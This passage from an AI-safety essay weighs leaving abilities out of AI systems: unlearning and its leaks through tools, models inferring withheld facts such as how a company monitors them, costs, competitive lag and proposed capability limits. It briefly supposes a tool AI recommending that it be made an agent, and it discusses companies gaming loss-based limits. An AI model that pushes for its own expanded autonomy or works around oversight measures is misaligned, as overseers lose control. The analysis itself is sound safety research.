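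Gu and colleagues partly repaired the problem by training RMU models to enter the internal state that normally accompanies a refusal. One repaired model declined 61% of questions at first and 45% on both occasions. A model unlearned with a different method declined 64% at first and 63% on both occasions. The tests covered only one subject, but they matter for an AI that designs molecules. If it has lost its knowledge of certain toxic compounds and doesn't recognize the gap, it may confidently describe one as safe. Admitting the gap would make it safer to use, but testers would still have to check by other means that the knowledge was gone.

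### Working out what the training data leave out

Scattered clues can reveal a withheld fact. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can make such inferences. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". The place was Paris, but the training data didn't include that fact. Each distance puts the city somewhere on a circle around a known place, and a few such circles meet at only one point. To make the task harder, the researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometers away and added small errors to the distances.

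When the researchers asked for the real names of Paris and four other disguised cities, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had worked out to answer questions about food. Given a choice between a typical food of the disguised city's country and foods of neighboring countries, they gave the correct answer a probability of 57%. The training data contained no questions about names or food, and the models did not reason in writing before they answered.

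In another experiment, models had to combine many weak clues. The researchers trained each model on individual flips of a biased coin, then tested which bias its answers favored. A person would need at least 122 flips to tell a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence. The answers favored the correct bias for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

A search of the training data would not have found the withheld fact in either experiment. Testing the model with the clues in its prompt could also have been misleading, because the inference happened during training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the distance clues in GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it reason in writing, it essentially failed to identify the cities.

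The conditions favored this kind of inference, since the training data contained little besides clues. The models were also unreliable, and the researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and current models are far more capable than either. Developers could test for this kind of inference by scattering clues to a harmless invented fact through the training data and asking the finished model about it. If the model works out the invented fact, it may also have worked out the facts they withheld.

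### Abilities that come from the rest of the system

A system can also get an ability from something its developers connect to the model. Search tools can supply facts that were filtered out of its training data, and notes can link short runs into a long plan. A model that designs molecules could also consult a second model to predict which of several reports a chemist would approve, then send that one. Tests of the model alone would miss all of these abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that even successful elicitation by fine-tuning doesn't indicate how much a model would gain from tools, or from a training run large enough to teach it something new.

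In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests can miss. They gave an agent invented personal details, such as a date of birth, and put each one in a single place: the model's parameters, its instructions, or a collection of records it could search. They then looked for the detail in everything the agent produced or received, including its written reasoning, its requests to tools, the tools' replies and its final answer.

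| Where the detail was | Queries on which it appeared (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|
| The instructions | 22% |
| Searchable text | 60% |
| A searchable database | 86% |

In all three cases, standard unlearning tests of the model correctly found nothing, because the detail had never been in its parameters. The comparison slightly favors Yu and colleagues' point, because they count a detail as leaked if it appears in a database's reply, even when the final answer leaves it out. But counting these details makes sense for safety, since an agent can act on anything a tool returns. They do not count details that someone could reconstruct from fragments in several places, so the figures may be too low in that respect.

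They also tested twenty published unlearning methods on details stored in the model's parameters, where such methods are supposed to work. None was shown to remove them. The only approach that made the agent withhold the right details and otherwise work normally was to scramble people's names before the model read them, which leaves the stored knowledge in place. The methods also ranked differently on different models, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

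### What a defensible claim would contain

No test supports the unqualified statement that a system lacks an ability. Developers can defend a narrower claim. For the molecule designer, it might be that the complete system, with its search tool and its notes, predicts chemists' reactions no better than a comparison model trained only on chemical structures, even after a stated amount of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' result has part of this form, because they report how much training on hazardous biology their filtered models withstood. A full claim would need to specify:

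- the version of the model and every tool, memory and other model it can use,
- who is assumed to be trying to restore the ability, and with how much data, computing power and access to the parameters,
- which elicitation methods the testers tried, and how often those methods recovered similar abilities that researchers had hidden,
- how quickly the system learned the ability compared with a model that never had it,
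- how it did on tasks where the ability would help, as well as on direct questions about it,
- which changes, such as a new tool or another round of training, would require new tests.

The tests should also resemble real use closely, since models that suspect a test may behave differently.

The claim that an ability is absent is most realistic for specific knowledge, such as how a company monitors its models. Developers can split that knowledge into separate facts, retrain the system on some of them and test it on the others. The claim that a system has no model of humans is harder to support, but still possible if the system has learned only from chemical data, since its developers can compare it with one trained on ordinary text. Planning is the hardest case because a comparison model that could not plan would also be bad at chemistry, mathematics and programming, so developers would learn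 little about planning itself from the difference between the two models. They could more plausibly claim a limit, for example that the system fails at tasks with more than 20 dependent steps even with its notes and tools, and test whether fine-tuning raises that limit.

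## What the restrictions cost

Leaving out an ability can make a system more expensive to train, worse at its task, or less attractive to customers than a rival without the restriction. Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, an AI that designs molecules but has no model of people might cost nothing extra to train and design molecules as well as any other system, yet lose its customers to a general assistant that also orders the chemicals and writes the grant application.

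The extra training expense is usually the smallest cost of the restrictions. Filtering a subject out of the training text can add less than 1% to the computation. Specialized systems also have fewer buyers to share the training expense, which is a bigger problem. Suppose a general model costs $100 million to train and has 10,000 business customers, or $10,000 per customer. A molecule designer that costs $10 million to train but has only 100 customers comes to $100,000 per customer.

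### From the cheapest omission to the most expensive

Nobody has measured the losses from all four omissions on one scale, so any ranking is a judgment. For a system with a bounded task, the order from smallest loss to largest is probably as follows.

| Ability left out | A task this spoils | A task this leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of itself and its situation | Upgrading the servers it runs on | Predicting a protein's shape |
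| Open-ended world model | Translating a newspaper | Estimating how tightly a molecule binds |
| Models of other minds | Tutoring a child who is stuck on fractions | Checking a formal proof |
| Long-horizon planning | Rewriting a large program in another language | Spotting a tumor on a scan |

Self-knowledge is the easiest ability to give up because very few tasks involve facts about the system doing them. Removing a few subjects from the world model reduces the AI's usefulness only a little, but allowing only a few reduces it much more, because developers may not know which subjects a skill depends on. Models of people are harder to give up because many users can't give exact instructions. A child stuck on fractions, for example, can't say what they have misunderstood.

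Losing the ability to plan would probably reduce an AI's usefulness the most, because so much valuable work consists of many dependent steps. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions an AI that translated a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Myopia reduces usefulness less, because a myopic system can still work through many steps if someone else supplies the foresight.

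A company that sells a general assistant would give up these abilities in a different order. Its product's value comes mostly from broad knowledge, so it might give up an open-ended world model last.

### Why tools tend to become agents

A *tool AI* only supplies information, and people decide what to do with it. An *agent AI* acts on its own. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep replacing tools with agents because agents perform better. One of Gwern's examples of a tool resembles the molecule designer. This tool learns from chemical structures labeled by whether they became useful drugs, then classifies new structures, and doctors run the trials.

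Part of the argument is that the pressure to remove human reviewers grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose a design cycle takes ten days, nine for computation and one for a chemist's review. Skipping the review would let the team run 11% more cycles, which is hardly worth the risk. If a better AI cuts the computation to 0.9 days, skipping the review would more than double the number of cycles.

People who work with an AI may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who only approve an AI's choices lose the skill they would need to check them.

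Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it learns from doses picked at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it can choose each dose after seeing the previous result, it can halve the remaining range with each test and needs only 10. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

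There is also a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so work as a tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof is only about performance, so an agent that performs slightly better than a tool still ranks higher even if it is far more dangerous.

The intelligence argument is a weaker objection to task-limited AI than it first appears. Much of what Gwern counts as agency is modest, such as a network choosing which part of an image to examine or which example to learn from next. A system that picks the next dose to test doesn't need to model the chemist, represent itself as an AI or plan beyond the experiment. Language models also gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting, though later training on scored problems now adds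 a lot.

The argument about speed is harder to answer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that companies are trying to make AI more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. As with Scientist AI, the tool might itself recommend being made into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for the tool's owner would make good use of every resource, including the AI.

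### What people used AI for in 2026

OpenAI's researchers give long tasks to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the results.

| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
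| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. A company that limited its agents to short tasks would therefore have given up more in October than in March, and METR's measurements of ever longer tasks suggest that this loss will keep growing.

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Agents finished an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring a training run requires knowing how developers train models and watch for problems, which is much of what a filter against situational awareness would remove. Omitting this knowledge could therefore substantially impair an AI company's own research agents, even though it is the omission that would least affect a molecule designer.

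Companies also sell personal agents that browse the web, buy things and send email on a customer's behalf. Such an agent needs all four abilities to some degree. It has to know whose account it is using, guess how the recipient will take a message, carry an errand through several steps and handle any subject that comes up. A task-limited version could, for example, reorder printer ink from one approved shop, but that would probably satisfy only a few customers.

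### Whether the year's mathematics needed the missing abilities

General-purpose models produced most of the major AI proofs of 2026, even though mathematics looks like a good subject for a restricted system. These proofs include that of the Riemann hypothesis. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions it among the causes of the year's excitement and fear. Genewein and colleagues list others, such as a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time.

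The problems required very little of what the restrictions would remove. A theorem about prime numbers is true whatever anyone believes, and a computer can check a formal proof without information about who wrote it. A prover doesn't need knowledge of elections, of how its judges think or of the fact that it is an AI. It does need to plan, because a long proof depends on choosing intermediate results that become useful much later, but all of that planning can stay within mathematics.

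However, the models may have needed broad training to become so good at proofs. They learned from human text, which contains people's explanations, false starts and ways of attacking a problem. Shah and Garrabrant disagreed about whether such training is necessary, and the proofs don't settle the question because nobody has trained a system of the same size on mathematics alone. The companies with the strongest models had no commercial reason to try, since the same model could both prove theorems and write software.

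### How soon a lead disappears

A company that restricts its systems when its rivals don't will fall behind them if the restrictions reduce performance by more than its lead. Comparing its systems with open-weight models is a useful way to measure that lead, since users can remove any restrictions from those models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of the best open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached their scores on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4.

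Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete, which means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

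Suppose a restriction sets the leading company's model back by two months of progress. It would still be a month ahead of Kimi, by Raschka's estimate. If the restriction set it back four months, the company would be selling a worse model than one anyone can download. Closed rivals would probably overtake it even sooner, since Mozilla reports that the top four models on a similar index in September were all closed.

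These figures could exaggerate the danger. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their real lead may be longer. Open-weight developers also learn from the leaders, and might slow down somewhat if the leaders did. A general index is also weak evidence about a specialized market. A drug company will keep buying a restricted AI for designing molecules if that AI still designs the best ones.

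Some companies do accept setbacks voluntarily. Landymore reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a 93-day lead. But Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, and a delay is a much smaller sacrifice than permanently giving up an ability that customers want.

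### Restrictions that everyone accepts

If every company accepts the same restriction, none of them loses customers to an unrestricted competitor. Training still costs more, and the systems still do some tasks worse.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes a restriction of this kind. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would have governments prevent systems from combining all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Developers could still build "Tool AI" that is superhuman but narrow, or general but under close human supervision. Autonomy partly corresponds to long-horizon planning, and generality to an open-ended world model. Aguirre's combination does not list self-knowledge or models of humans separately, so a supervised general adviser could understand its users well enough to manipulate them.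 He would therefore also require more capable tools to be more controllable.

Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine all three properties, so nobody would have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection from this rule. Strict liability can make a restricted system more profitable than an unrestricted one, but it works poorly for harms larger than any company could pay for. Suppose an unrestricted system earns 120 a year and a restricted one earns 100. If the unrestricted system has a 1% chance each year of doing damage worth 5,000, its developer expects to pay 50 a year, which leaves 70, less than the restricted system earns. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying 1,000, the expected payment is only 10, which leaves 110, and the unrestricted system is more profitable.

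Aguirre also proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, enforced partly by security features in the chips. He argues that this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialized hardware. The limits would need regular revision. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a fixed limit would allow systems that had once needed 27 times as much computation.

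### Limiting overall ability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies limit AI's overall capability. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested shared limits based on a measure called *perplexity* (Stanciuc 2026: *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold (OpenAI: *People must remain in control of the future*). They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding (Faisal 2026: *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

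The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called this a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Downes has a point if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, but the criticism is too harsh if somebody other than the developers decides.

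Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a floor that perplexity may not go below. (A model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity.)

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them toward more reinforcement learning. Companies measure loss after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code or solve science problems.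 A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its models by rewarding them for success on long tasks. Myopia is meant to avoid this kind of training, so a limit on loss might lead to more long-horizon planning.

A limit on overall ability caps a model's average performance, while leaving out an ability removes it entirely. A model under the limit could still have all four contested abilities at a modest level, which might be enough to deceive someone. A molecule designer trained only on chemical structures would predict ordinary text very badly, so it would pass any perplexity limit even if it encoded more knowledge of poisons than any chemist has.

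The two approaches could also interfere with each other. Filtering a subject out of the training text makes a model worse at predicting text on that subject. If the test includes such text, a company could stay within the limit by leaving something harmless, such as poetry, out of the training text while making the model better at hacking. Still, a company can calculate perplexity in an afternoon, which is an advantage over trying to prove that a model cannot plan.

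### What limited systems could still deliver

Restrictions would be easier to accept if people could get most of what they want without the missing abilities. *A song for a better future with AI*, a forum post, repeats its writer's 2023 argument that narrow tools like AlphaFold could achieve almost everything AGI could and would be unlikely to escape control. This seems right for many scientific goals, such as finding a drug that blocks a known enzyme. The argument is much less convincing for work that people value because they don't have to supervise it.

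If computing prices keep falling, a society that stopped at a given level of AI ability would keep gaining from it for years, as more people could afford to use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. They expect the abilities of today's AI to become a cheap commodity sold by many suppliers.

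But they make an exception for tasks that require the most capable models, such as tasks where someone is working against the user. A rival's more intelligent AI doesn't stop a drug from working, but it may defeat a defense against hackers. Barry estimates that attackers can download models that match the best closed ones of six or seven months ago. A defender who used only systems as capable as the best of a year ago would be five or six months behind those attackers. Barak and Edelman's hope that people with short-term AI could hold off a long-term planner depends on the short-term AI being very good.

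Limited systems might also make a later unrestricted one more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* describes language models as a store of planning ability that later agents could use immediately. The post suggests that since people will build agents anyway, it may be better to build them early, while the store is small. By 2026 companies had already connected their best language models to agents, which removed much of the overhang even though nobody had deliberately rushed to build agents. The worry still applies to restricted systems that any agent can query, such as a molecule designer open to the public. Its owner could limit who uses it, but that would help only while nobody else offered an equally good one.
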